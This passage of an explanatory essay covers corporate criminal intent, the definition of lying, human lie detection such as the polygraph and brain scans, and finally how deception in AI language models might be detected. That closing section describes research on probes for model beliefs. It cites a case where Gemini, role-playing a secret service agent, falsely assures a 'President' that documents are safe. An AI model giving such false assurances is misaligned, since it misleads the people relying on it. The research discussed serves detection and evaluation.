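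American federal courts start from the rule of respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The rule attributes to a company whatever an employee knows within the scope of the job, and treats an employee's wilful act on the job as the company's own. The simple bank is innocent under this rule, because neither employee knows that a report is due. It would be guilty if the teller understood the limit and skipped the report to please the customer, even if the bank's manual forbade this. At the real trial, a former teller testified that one of the head tellers had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

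Under English law's traditional identification doctrine, a company has the state of mind of the people who represent its "directing mind and will". According to *Catching the Corporate Conscience*, by the Australian law professor Elise Bant (2022), they include the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior people. The bank would therefore be guilty if its managing director told the branches to skip reports, but not if only a teller was dishonest. The doctrine makes large companies harder to convict than small ones, because directors of large companies rarely see individual transactions. In 2023 Parliament extended companies' liability to economic crimes committed by their senior managers.

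Neither rule covers the simple bank, because different people know the two facts that matter. The trial judge in the Bank of New England case got around this problem by telling the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew through their work. If three employees each knew part of a rule, the bank knew all of it. On appeal, the bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit replied that companies divide knowledge among their departments, and that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single person had combined the information.

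If knowledge is a matter of causal role, the bank had the stronger argument. The teller's information was never combined with the clerk's, so the two together could not guide anything the simple bank did. Like the self-driving car whose steering never received the camera's estimate, the simple bank lacks the knowledge it needs, in this case that a report is due. Courts have a good reason to say that it does know, since a company could otherwise protect itself by keeping its staff from sharing information. That reason supports attributing knowledge to the company, but it does not show that the company already had the knowledge in a functional sense.

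To convict the Bank of New England, the jury had to find, in addition to knowledge, either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". The judge did not let them combine different employees' partial intentions into one. To assess indifference, they were to consider how the bank taught its staff the law, checked that they obeyed it and responded to new information. For example, law enforcement officers told the branch in August 1984 that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report the latest one, but it did not.

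Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, courts can similarly consider a company's culture, which is defined to include attitudes, policies and practices. A company can authorise or permit an offence through a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" (quoted in Bant, 2025, *Rethinking Corporate Groups*). Suppose the simple bank pays tellers a bonus for keeping large customers, and managers mock anyone who asks about the forms. A court could then find the bank at fault even if nobody there had decided to break the law.

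| What happened at the bank | Employee's mind | Senior officer's mind | Sum of staff knowledge | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teller and the clerk each know half | No fault | No fault | Knowledge, but not wilfulness | Fault only if the culture led to the failure |
| The teller skips reports against orders | Fault | No fault | Adds nothing, since the teller knows everything | No fault |
| The managing director tells branches to skip reports | Fault | Fault | Adds nothing, since the director knows everything | Fault |
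| Bonuses and mockery stop tellers from asking | Fault only if an employee knew | Fault only if a senior officer knew | Knowledge only if staff knew all the parts between them | Fault |

### Finding a mind in files and routines

The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis defends a functional account of corporate knowledge. Roughly, a company knows something if the information does for the company what knowledge does for a person. Bant credits him with observing that people support their minds with recipes, maps and notes. Someone who cannot remember a friend's address but always looks it up in a notebook can still find the house, and a company's files could play a similar role.

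On such an account, a company's knowledge depends on whether it can use the information. If the simple bank's computer added up each customer's cash withdrawals and used the total to set their overdraft limit, the bank would know about the $12,000 even if no employee had ever read the figure. The bank would not know about it if the total sat in a file that neither staff nor software could search.

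Bant's own theory, "systems intentionality", starts from how a company operates, whatever its official policies say. She thinks a company's systems both reveal its state of mind and constitute it. Her usual example is a cook who follows a cake recipe. We can tell from the steps, without reading anyone's mind, that the cook means to bake a cake. This holds even if a machine beats the eggs or a helper adds the flour in the mistaken hope of ruining the cake. If the cook claims to be baking a cake but follows the steps for pancakes week after week, we should conclude that the cook means to make pancakes.

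Bant treats a company's systems as deliberate because they exist for some purpose, and presumes that the company knows the features they need to work. The company can argue that something went wrong, as a cook can when the food processor breaks, but it has to prove this. Whether the company also aimed at a particular result is a separate question.

Suppose the simple bank trains every teller to count cheques instead of cash. On Bant's model, the bank intends to count cheques and knows that it does, but it may not intend to break the law. Here one can apply the counterfactual test of intention and ask what the bank would do if its large customers were certain to stay anyway. If it would then count the cash, it was counting cheques to keep those customers. If not, it may just have misread the regulations.

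The cooking analogy is harder to apply when software runs the system. In *Zonia Holdings Pty Ltd v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia considered a case in which, from November 2012 to September 2015, Commonwealth Bank failed to send the authorities tens of thousands of reports about large cash deposits at its machines. The bank blamed a coding error. Bant accepts that systems can fail by mistake, but thinks that the longer a company leaves an error uncorrected, the more it looks like a choice. That inference is good only if the company had some way of noticing the error. Unlike a cook, who can see that the cake has come out flat, a bank may receive no signal when its software fails to send a report.

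### How far Australian courts have accepted Bant's model

Bant's model came before Australia's highest court in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case about a college that offered vocational courses paid for with government loans. The college knew that some people might enrol without realising it or might be unsuitable for the courses. It nevertheless removed safeguards from its enrolment process, which made it more likely that such people would still be enrolled when it could claim their fees. The High Court dismissed the appeals against findings that the college had acted unconscionably and that its former acting chief executive was knowingly involved.

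The seven judges wrote six judgments. Justice Gordon cited Bant and wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Justice Edelman held that a court could find a company's intention in its system without first identifying a person who had that intention. Bant thinks Justices Steward and Beech-Jones arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis, and Cheong also counts them as supporters in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*. Four of the seven judges therefore appear to have accepted systems reasoning, though not all in the same form.

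The difference between Gordon's and Edelman's accounts could decide a case. Edelman described a system that a company had built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company". Gordon allowed that a system might grow out of everyday practice. If the simple bank's tellers had learned from one another to count cheques, their habit could be the bank's intention under Gordon's account, but might not be under Edelman's. Bant prefers Gordon's broader account because Edelman's could let a company escape responsibility for a long-standing abuse that its directors had failed to notice.

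The case was also a civil one about consumer protection. Two days after the decision, Bant suggested in an email to other lawyers, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (2024), that the reasoning arguably applied to both civil and criminal law. In her 2025 article, she is more cautious and calls the High Court's endorsement "necessarily partial and constrained", in part because the judges could address only the issues before them.

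Later decisions have extended the model's use, but not to criminal law. In 2025 the Federal Court imposed substantial penalties on the college, its parent company and a senior figure, according to Sprintlaw's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd*, but these too followed from the consumer-law findings. In April 2026 a judge of the Supreme Court of Victoria approved the model as a way to prove the state of mind required for misfeasance in public office, according to *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026), from Bant's university, the University of Western Australia. Misfeasance is a civil wrong, but it involves the deliberate or reckless abuse of public power, so the approval brings the model closer to the mental states that criminal courts look for.

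Cheong argues that English courts are moving in the same direction without saying so, in cases about whether parent companies owe a duty of care to people their subsidiaries harm. But these are negligence cases, so the claimants did not have to show that any company intended the harm.

### Judgments that no member makes

Some philosophers think that groups have minds, regardless of how the law treats them. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it represents the world, has aims and acts on its representations to achieve those aims. They also show that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members.

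Suppose a bank must file a report only if three conditions hold: the cheques form one transaction, the rule covers business accounts and the customer has no exemption. Each of the bank's three directors rejects a different condition.

| | One transaction? | Business accounts covered? | No exemption? | Report due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
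| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition and derives the conclusion from those votes, the bank will judge that a report is due, even though every director thinks it is not. If the board votes only on the conclusion, the bank's judgment will contradict the majority view on the conditions. To keep its policies consistent, a bank therefore needs a procedure that can sometimes overrule all its members. Predicting whether this bank will file a report requires looking at its procedure, because polling the directors would give the wrong answer.

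List and Pettit think a group such as a corporation can be responsible for what it does. They set three conditions, none of which mentions feeling: the group has to face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and gather evidence about what is at stake, and control which option it takes.

Kendy Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, defends a similar view within Kantian ethics, which demands more of a moral agent. She considers three increasingly strict accounts of Kantian agency and argues that firms can satisfy them all without felt experience. In her view, a firm can act on principles that everyone could adopt and treat people as ends in themselves. It can also give itself those principles and act out of respect for the moral law. The strictest account also requires it to draw on insights from empathy, as far as morality requires them, and Hess argues that a firm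 can do this too.

A bank might satisfy the strictest account by asking its staff how a widow would feel about receiving a letter on her husband's overdraft, and then rewriting the letter. The bank would use what empathy reveals without feeling empathy itself. But its staff could answer only because they have feelings themselves.

### Whose experience?

This dependence on the staff suggests an objection to using corporate convictions as a precedent. A company may feel nothing itself, but it consists partly of people who do, whereas a human-like machine that felt nothing would contain no such people to supply the experience it lacked.

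The objection succeeds against convictions that rest on one person's state of mind. If a bank is guilty because of what a teller knew, the court attributes to the bank both the teller's knowledge and whatever the teller felt in having it, so the conviction doesn't show whether guilt requires feeling. The objection is weaker when a court adds up what several people knew. The simple bank's teller may have felt the weight of the cash and the clerk may have felt bored by the regulations, but neither felt any awareness that a report was missing. A court can infer a third fact from what two people knew, but it is hard to see how their experiences could combine into one that neither of them had.

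Someone who thinks that experience matters could reply that the guilty thought need not be felt, as long as the company contains people who understand what it is to wrong someone. That would explain why a company can be guilty and the duplicate cannot. But it would also make the company's guilt depend on an ability that its staff may never have used in the case. If the teller and the clerk never spoke to each other or thought about the harm that unreported cash can do, their capacity for remorse played no part in the bank's failure.

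Many lawyers would say that corporations have no minds. An introductory article in LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, calls corporate consciousness a "legal fiction" and says a company can think only through human beings. Some of Edelman's language also suggests a fiction, since he wrote that the law treats a company "as though the system, as a construct, were a natural person".

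To see whether a company's intent is more than its employees' intent, we can vary how the company works while keeping its employees' thoughts the same. Under respondeat superior, a teller who deliberately hides a withdrawal makes a careful bank just as guilty as a careless one, so the bank's "intent" seems to be little more than a label for the teller's. Courts can distinguish the two banks by using the tests of culture and flagrant indifference, which take into account training, checks and responses to warnings. Calling the result a state of mind may still be a legal fiction, but the verdict depends on real features of the company.

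### Guilt and desert

The law professor Amy Sepinwall objects instead that even if a company can form intentions, it is not a proper target of blame, because it cannot feel emotions and so cannot feel guilt. This resembles Madva's case against blaming zombies. Sepinwall's argument would rule out blaming the bank even if the bank had planned its offence in detail and could explain why it was wrong.

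Gunnar Björnsson and Hess reply in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that companies can have states that do much of what guilt does in people. After its conviction, a bank might admit the offence, search its records for other missing reports and stop paying the bonuses that had encouraged tellers to look away. A bank that did this only to avoid another fine would stop searching once prosecutors could no longer bring charges, whereas a bank with something like guilt would continue. But it would still not feel the sting of guilt, and if Sepinwall is right that blame requires that feeling, the bank could not properly be blamed.

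The many convictions of companies prove that lawyers can define a company's guilty mind, and persuade juries that the company had one, without asking what it feels. They cannot settle this disagreement, because a legal system can convict something that deserves no blame. In 1386 a court in the French town of Falaise had a pig hanged for killing a child, and hardly anyone now takes the sentence as evidence that the pig was guilty. Companies are much better candidates for blame than pigs, because they can consider reasons and change their rules. Those abilities make it sensible to address the law to companies, but they do not show that companies deserve to suffer a penalty.

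Legislators can also have reasons other than desert to punish companies, such as deterrence. The First Circuit explained that Congress made repeated reporting failures a serious crime so that offenders could not dismiss the penalties as "a mere cost of doing business". A large fine may achieve this whether or not the bank deserves it.

Whether a company can deserve punishment still matters to its shareholders. A fine on a bank lowers the value of its shares, even for investors who have never heard of the branch involved. If the bank deserves the fine, their loss is a side effect of deserved punishment, like the hardship a prison sentence causes a prisoner's children. If a company cannot deserve anything, the only justification for their loss is that fining the bank is useful.

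## Lying and lie detection in people

Suppose a regulator asks a bank whether it has filed every required report, and the bank says yes. If the employees who wrote the answer had just read a list of thirty-one missing reports, most people would say the bank lied. If a software fault had hidden the missing reports from everyone, the same answer would be a mistake. The difference depends on a state of mind, as it does between murder and accidental killing. Inventors have built machines to detect lies, which raises the question of whether they measure anything the liar feels.

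### What makes a statement a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of lying as telling another person something you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. A witness who remembers a green getaway car as blue, and says it was blue, is mistaken but not lying, because she believes what she says.

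A lie need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta thinks the man is with his cousins. To mislead the guards, he says the man is in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. Ibbieta lied, although he told the truth by accident. England's Perjury Act 1911 likewise makes it perjury for a witness to wilfully make a material statement that he "knows to be false or does not believe to be true".

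A speaker can mislead without lying by saying something true that they believe. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had glandular fever for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Under American law, a misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true. When a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he answered that his company had once had one. He had also had a personal account and was convicted of perjury, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1973 because his answer was literally true.

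Philosophers disagree most about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. A witness might give false evidence because he is afraid of the defendant, without expecting or wanting anyone to believe him. Some philosophers say he is not lying, while others say he is, because he has vouched for something he believes to be false. The Perjury Act does not mention an intention to deceive, so he could be guilty of perjury either way.

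Another group of definitions treats lying as a breach of trust. Charles Fried holds that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true, and that a liar breaks this promise as he makes it. A person can invite trust and abuse it without any particular feeling. A salesman who has told customers the same lie every day for ten years, and no longer feels guilty, is lying as much as he was on his first day. A functional duplicate of him would say the same thing for the same commission, and whether it was lying would depend on whether it had beliefs and intentions.

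The traditional definition also requires the liar to believe that she is addressing a person, so she cannot lie to something she believes is a goldfish or a robot. If people learned that the duplicate felt nothing and concluded that it was not a person, they could still cheat it, but their false statements to it would not count as lies under this definition. Some philosophers reject this condition. English fraud law does not require it either, since under the Fraud Act 2006 a false representation to a machine can be fraud even if no human reads it.

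### Deception by animals

Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes of females of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that fly over to mate. Biologists call this deception, but it is not lying, because the *Photuris* female makes no statement and presumably has no beliefs about the male's beliefs.

Biologists usually define this kind of deception by its effects. In an influential account, the philosopher Brian Skyrms says that a signal carries misinformation if it makes something false more probable or something true less probable. Suppose a male has a 10% chance of finding a mate in a patch of grass, and a flash raises this to 80%. The flash carries log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.1) = 3 bits of information about a mate, and if the grass hides a predator instead, those bits are misinformation. Skyrms counts misinformation as deception only if it systematically benefits the sender and harms the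 receiver, which excludes honest false alarms.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue against using benefit to the deceiver or harm to the deceived to distinguish deception from error. People tell white lies that help the person they deceive, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Yeroen, a chimpanzee who had hurt his hand in a fight with his rival Nikkie, limped only when Nikkie was nearby. This looks like deception even if Nikkie lost nothing by leaving him alone.

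They propose instead that something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming others and succeeds. A thing's function, in their sense, is the effect that explains why it exists. Natural selection gave the firefly's flash its function, and a human deceiver's intention can give a forged letter its function. This definition separates deception from error without reference to harm. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a shadow for a hawk and gives an alarm call misinforms the group, but the call is not deceptive, since such calls exist because they usually warn of real predators.

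"Function" here refers to history, whereas a functional account of guilt is about what a state does now. If lightning happened to assemble a perfect copy of a *Photuris* female, she would catch as many males, but on Artiga and Paternotte's account her flashes would have no function yet, so they would not deceive them. A duplicate roofer assembled the same way could still deceive the police with a false alibi if it intended to mislead them, because the intention would give the alibi its function.

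Some writers define lying as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information, which would make the firefly a liar. That definition is too broad for a court, which has to distinguish a witness who invents an alibi from one who honestly confuses Tuesday with Wednesday.

### Judging a robot that says something false

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people apply the idea of lying to robots. His participants read about Ken, who works at a hotel reception desk. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want her disturbed, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In half of the stories the manager was in her office, and in the other half she had just gone out, so Ken's statement was accidentally true. Each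 person read one version. Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States and kept 333 after attention and comprehension checks.

| | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |

(The percentages for intention follow from the regression that Kneer reports.)

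Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved on a scale from 1 to 7. They blamed him less when his statement happened to be true, but they blamed the robot about as much as the human. Kneer's conclusion that people apply the concept of lying to robots just as they do to humans is a little too strong. When the statement was true, participants were clearly less willing to say that the robot intended to deceive than that the human did, and a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

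The story also describes what Ken "thinks", so participants didn't have to decide whether a robot can have beliefs. It doesn't mention whether the robot feels anything. Participants in Joshua Shepherd's study read stories that explicitly described humanoid machines as having no feelings, and they tended not to hold the machines responsible. The two results are compatible if Kneer's participants imagined a robot with some inner life, or never considered whether it had one.

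Such judgments also change with the setting and with how the machine is presented. Kneer mentions other research in which people accepted that a robot's painting was art but denied that the robot had wanted to make a painting. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 participants watched either one of three short videos about AI language models or no video. Presenting the models as companions affected which mental capacities people thought they had. A jury's willingness to call a machine a liar might therefore depend on which side describes the machine more persuasively.

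### The polygraph and arousal

People are poor at spotting lies without help. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* cites nearly 300 tests in which people correctly sorted truths from lies 53% to 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

The polygraph records pulse, blood pressure, breathing and the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweat. Police most often use it for the comparison question test. As *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* describes it, an examiner asks about the crime ("Did you rob the Mart last night?") and adds comparison questions such as "Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?" Most people have, but are reluctant to admit it. The theory is that a robber will react more strongly to the question about the robbery, while an innocent person will worry more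 about the comparison question.

A polygraph measures arousal, and lying is only one cause of arousal. An innocent man who knows he could go to prison for a robbery may react strongly to any mention of it. A guilty man can bite his tongue during the comparison questions to make his reactions to them larger. Iacono, in *Effective Policing*, concludes that the test has a weak theoretical basis, is biased against innocent people, and cannot provide evidence of either deception or truthfulness.

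Nobody knows how often the polygraph test is wrong in real investigations. The US National Academy of Sciences reached that conclusion in 2003, although it accepted that the test does better than chance. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) found that the quality of research had barely improved and that the Academy's conclusions still stood, despite supporters' claims that the test is at least 90% accurate.

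Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, are more favourable. They combined 138 datasets and found an effect size of 0.69, which measures how closely the test results matched the truth. They think the test can be accurate and that laboratory results carry over to real cases, though they admit that the field research has limitations and that problems within the polygraph profession reduce accuracy. One of them worked for Converus, a company that sells lie detection tests, which is a reason to want independent confirmation of the result.

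It is hard to measure the accuracy of a lie detection test from real cases because researchers often rely on confessions to establish guilt. Suppose that 100 guilty suspects take the test, and 70 fail. The police interrogate those 70, and 35 confess. The 30 who passed go home without confessing. A researcher who studies only the cases confirmed by confession will find that the test was right about all 35, although it missed 30% of the guilty suspects.

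Even a test that is 90% accurate would flag many innocent people if few of those tested were guilty. If an employer tests 1,000 staff to find 10 thieves, the test will flag 9 of the thieves and 99 of the 990 innocent staff.

Most American courts exclude polygraph results or admit them only under restrictions, although New Mexico admits them more readily. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials and noted that experts disagreed about its reliability. Police still find the polygraph useful, partly because suspects who believe in it may confess. Faunce (2018) notes that it has sped up confessions and convictions despite doubts about its validity.

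### Testing for recognition

The concealed information test uses similar equipment to check whether a suspect recognises details of a crime. An examiner might ask which item the thief took from the shop, then name a gold watch, a diamond ring, a silver brooch, a pearl necklace and a pair of cufflinks. The thief should react more to the stolen item than to the others. An innocent person who has not heard about the theft has no reason to react more to one item than another, however frightened he is.

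Examiners can therefore estimate the chance of a false accusation in advance. With five equally plausible items per question, an innocent person will react most strongly to the correct one about a fifth of the time. Over six questions, this will happen four or more times in only about 1.7% of tests. The comparison question test doesn't allow this calculation, because nobody can predict how much an innocent person will react to an accusation.

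The test performs well in laboratories. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes a review of 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants. On average, people with the hidden knowledge and people without it differed by 1.55 standard deviations in their skin response. In studies where participants carried out a mock crime, the difference was 2.1. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would correctly classify about 85% of mock criminals and innocent people.

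A smaller study, *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones. But the examiner had excluded 5 of the 39 tests after spotting deep breathing, finger movements and other attempts to beat the machine. If these count as failures, the success rate falls from 88% to 77%.

In real cases, the police need details that the culprit noticed and no newspaper has printed. Recognising such a detail does not prove that someone is the thief, since a customer who saw the theft would also recognise the stolen watch.

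The test also cannot reveal intent. Suppose one roofer murders his enemy by pushing a slate onto him, and another accidentally kills someone when a slate he had checked breaks under him. Both would recognise the slate, the street and the victim, so even a perfect test of memory would give the same result for both.

### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. In laboratory studies, parts of the prefrontal cortex tend to be more active when people lie, perhaps because lying requires them to hold back the truth. But a rehearsed lie may be easy to tell, and an honest witness may struggle to describe something complicated.

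People can also learn to defeat the scanner. In a 2011 study by Giorgio Ganis and colleagues, a scan for concealed information identified every participant correctly. Its accuracy fell to 33% when participants made imperceptible finger or toe movements each time they saw certain irrelevant items.

Lorne Semrau, an American psychologist on trial for healthcare fraud, tried to use brain scans to prove his honesty. One indicated that he was lying about some of the charges. The head of the scanning company blamed fatigue and scanned him again, and the new result was favourable. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the evidence, partly because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory.

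A more basic weakness of many experiments is that the participants may not be lying at all on the traditional definition, which requires an intention to make someone believe something false. The researcher tells them to give false answers, and both sides know this, so they have no such intention. A scanner that recognises the brain activity behind these answers may be detecting obedience to an odd instruction.

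*Lie Detection*, a review of the field, finds that physiological tests, brain-based tests and careful analysis of what people say all detect lies better than judging by someone's manner. But their success rates remain well below the standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Recognising a face without knowing it

People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces, sometimes including those of their own family. In 1984 the neuropsychologist Russell Bauer adapted the concealed information test for L.F., a patient who had prosopagnosia after a head injury. Bauer showed him photographs of famous people and relatives and read out five names with each. L.F. did about as well as someone guessing when asked to pick the right name, but his skin responded most strongly to that name about 60% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. A year later, Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio reported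 that two patients with prosopagnosia had larger skin responses to familiar faces than to strangers' faces, although they could not tell which faces they knew.

These studies suggest that a recognition test can detect information that a person has stored but cannot consciously use. Suppose the police show L.F. a photograph of a murdered neighbour. He says he has never seen her, but his skin response jumps. He is not lying, because he does not believe his statement is false, even though something in his brain distinguishes her face from a stranger's. An examiner might wrongly conclude that he is hiding something.

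A weak skin response would not prove ignorance either. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. In 1997 Hadyn Ellis and colleagues found that these patients could recognise familiar faces but did not show the usual larger skin response to them.

None of this shows that someone could lie without feeling anything. L.F. had no sense that a face was familiar, but he also could not use the information to answer a question or greet a friend. Felt and accessible consciousness failed together, as they do in blindsight. The studies also involved a handful of people with brain damage, so they do not show how often a healthy suspect reacts to something he cannot recall.

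### Whether a brain state can be a lie

*Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?* (Levy, 2014) sets out and answers an argument by the legal scholars Michael Pardo and Dennis Patterson that much talk of finding lies in the brain is confused. They hold that people, not brains, lie, decide and know things. They see the mind as a set of abilities, and behaviour as the proper standard for judging whether someone has exercised them. On their view, a scan can provide evidence that a man is lying, but the brain activity it records is not the lie. If he were in the same brain state while plainly telling the truth, nobody would say he was lying.

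They ask what could justify saying that a defendant knows a fact about a crime if his brain shows the supposed signs of knowledge but nothing he does ever reflects it. L.F. comes close to this description, although his skin did respond.

Levy replies that the way we first identify something does not settle what it is. People identified water as the stuff in rivers and lakes that freezes at 0°C, and later discovered that it was H₂O. If they then found some H₂O that did not freeze at 0°C, they would have to decide whether to call it water, and need not follow the old description. Similarly, people first identified memory by what others could recall, but researchers may find better signs of it. Levy thinks we could reasonably say that someone has a memory of an event she sincerely denies knowing about, since people can have a memory without being able to retrieve it, as when a name is on the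 tip of their tongue.

Levy's reply works better for memory than for lying. A brain may store a memory, but a lie requires a statement, a listener and a setting in which people expect the truth. An actor on stage could conceivably have the same brain activity as a liar while saying the same words, and he would not be lying. Levy could accept this, because he thinks that mental states depend partly on things outside the brain.

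The dispute also matters less to a court than it may seem. Levy points out that even if Pardo and Patterson were right about what a lie is, a brain scan could be reliable evidence of lying, as long as brain activity plays an essential part in producing the lie. Similarly, a footprint can help convict a burglar even though it is not itself the burglary. Levy agrees with them that brain-based lie detection is not ready for court, because researchers have studied unrepresentative groups, people's brains vary, and nobody knows how well suspects could cheat the test. He expects further research to solve these problems.

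Pardo and Patterson treat behaviour as the standard for mental states, and the duplicate behaves exactly as a liar does. But they also think that only a conscious person can have mental states. The duplicate can lie if "conscious" means awake and able to think and act. If it means capable of feeling, the duplicate cannot lie despite its behaviour, so behaviour is not the final standard.

### Accuracy in duplicates and in other systems

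A lie detector would apparently work as well on a duplicate as on a person:

1. Lie detectors respond only to physical signals, such as sweat, breathing and blood flow.
2. An atom-for-atom duplicate of a man would produce the same signals as he does on every occasion.
3. So every detector would give the same readings for both of them.
4. The duplicate lies whenever the man does.
5. So every detector is exactly as accurate on the duplicate as on the man.

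If a polygraph catches 80 of the man's 100 lies and wrongly flags 15 of his 100 true statements, it will do the same with the duplicate. A duplicate made of other materials would need to copy his body as well as his mind to get the same results, because an fMRI scanner, for example, would detect nothing useful in a brain without blood.

Someone who thinks that belief requires feeling will deny that the duplicate ever lies, and so will count all 95 flagged statements as false alarms, even though the machine and its readings have not changed. The argument therefore cannot prove that lying is functional, just as the argument from what a trial can prove could not show that guilt is functional. But it does show that a detector's success is not evidence that it has detected a feeling. Fear may well make a liar sweat, but the polygraph would record the same sweat if something unfelt had caused it.

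Even the readings lose their meaning when the system being tested does not work as a human being does. A breathalyser estimates the alcohol in a driver's blood from the alcohol in his breath, often by assuming that blood contains about 2,100 times as much as the same volume of breath. That ratio comes from human bodies. It would hold for the driver's duplicate, but a reading from a brewery's air vent would not measure blood alcohol.

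A lie-detection method that works on some people may not work on others. A drug that slows the heart can change a polygraph chart, and a method tested only on students may fail with a frightened suspect or a practised fraudster. For a company or a computer program, researchers would have to establish the link between signal and lie from the beginning. They would need an independent way to find out what the system treats as true, so that they could collect clear lies and compare them with honest errors. They would also have to include fiction, quotations and other false sentences that nobody offers as true, then check whether the signal still identified lies in cases they had not used to find it. Probes, which look for signs of deception in an AI model's internal activity, need this testing because findings about human sweat or blood flow do not apply to them.

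## Lie detection in AI systems

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether the bank charges for overdrafts, and the chatbot wrongly says no. If the bank introduced the charge after developers trained the chatbot, the answer was probably just a mistake. The chatbot lied in the traditional sense only if something in it treated the charge as real while it tried to make the customer believe there was none, but the customer sees the same words on the screen in either case.

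### What would count as a belief

Most chatbots run on a language model, a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) calls it misleading to say that a bare model has beliefs. A bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. He thinks it becomes more fitting to talk about belief as these systems become more sophisticated.

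Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a language model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. They compare this to natural selection, which favours reproduction rather than truth but still produced people who track the truth on some subjects. They are answering sceptics who say that a language model cannot believe anything because all it does is predict text. In their view, this objection confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it.

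*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model can carry information without believing it. To continue a flat-earther's speech, a model has to represent a flat Earth, but it need not believe in one. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four requirements for an internal representation to count as a belief, and a model can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning that the representation should mostly mark true sentences as true on subjects the model ought to know about. Accuracy alone isn't enough. An early method for reading beliefs from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but the test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so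 the method was not simply detecting truth.

That failure also violates the second requirement, coherence. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its negation as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. The third requirement, uniformity, is that the model should represent truth the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this requirement as pragmatic. A model that represented truth differently for each subject might still track it, but it would be hard to tell what the model believed about a new subject.

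Their last requirement, use, comes closest to a causal role. The representation has to help determine what the model writes. They imagine asking a model which to take into the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could alter the model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation was guiding its advice.

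A functional duplicate of a human would meet all four requirements without feeling anything. Someone who thinks real belief requires feeling can still use David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing this, whether or not it does. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) similarly allows us to call a model's statements "quasi-assertions", but denies that the name alone shows they inform people differently. A customer deceived about overdraft charges would lose as much money from a quasi-lie as from a lie.

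Other philosophers see no need for the prefix. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that, on this view, some of what language models write is evidence that they have beliefs, desires and intentions. But a successful liar behaves as if it believed what it says, so an interpreter who wants to detect the lie has to examine the system's behaviour in other situations or its internal workings.

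### Playing a part

Language models readily play characters, so it is often unclear whether a false statement is the model's own or the character's. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the example of a prompt that told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro it was a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and that nobody else knew about a security incident. When the "President" asked whether the documents were safe, Gemini assured him that they were. It also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that Gemini believed it was really in this situation.

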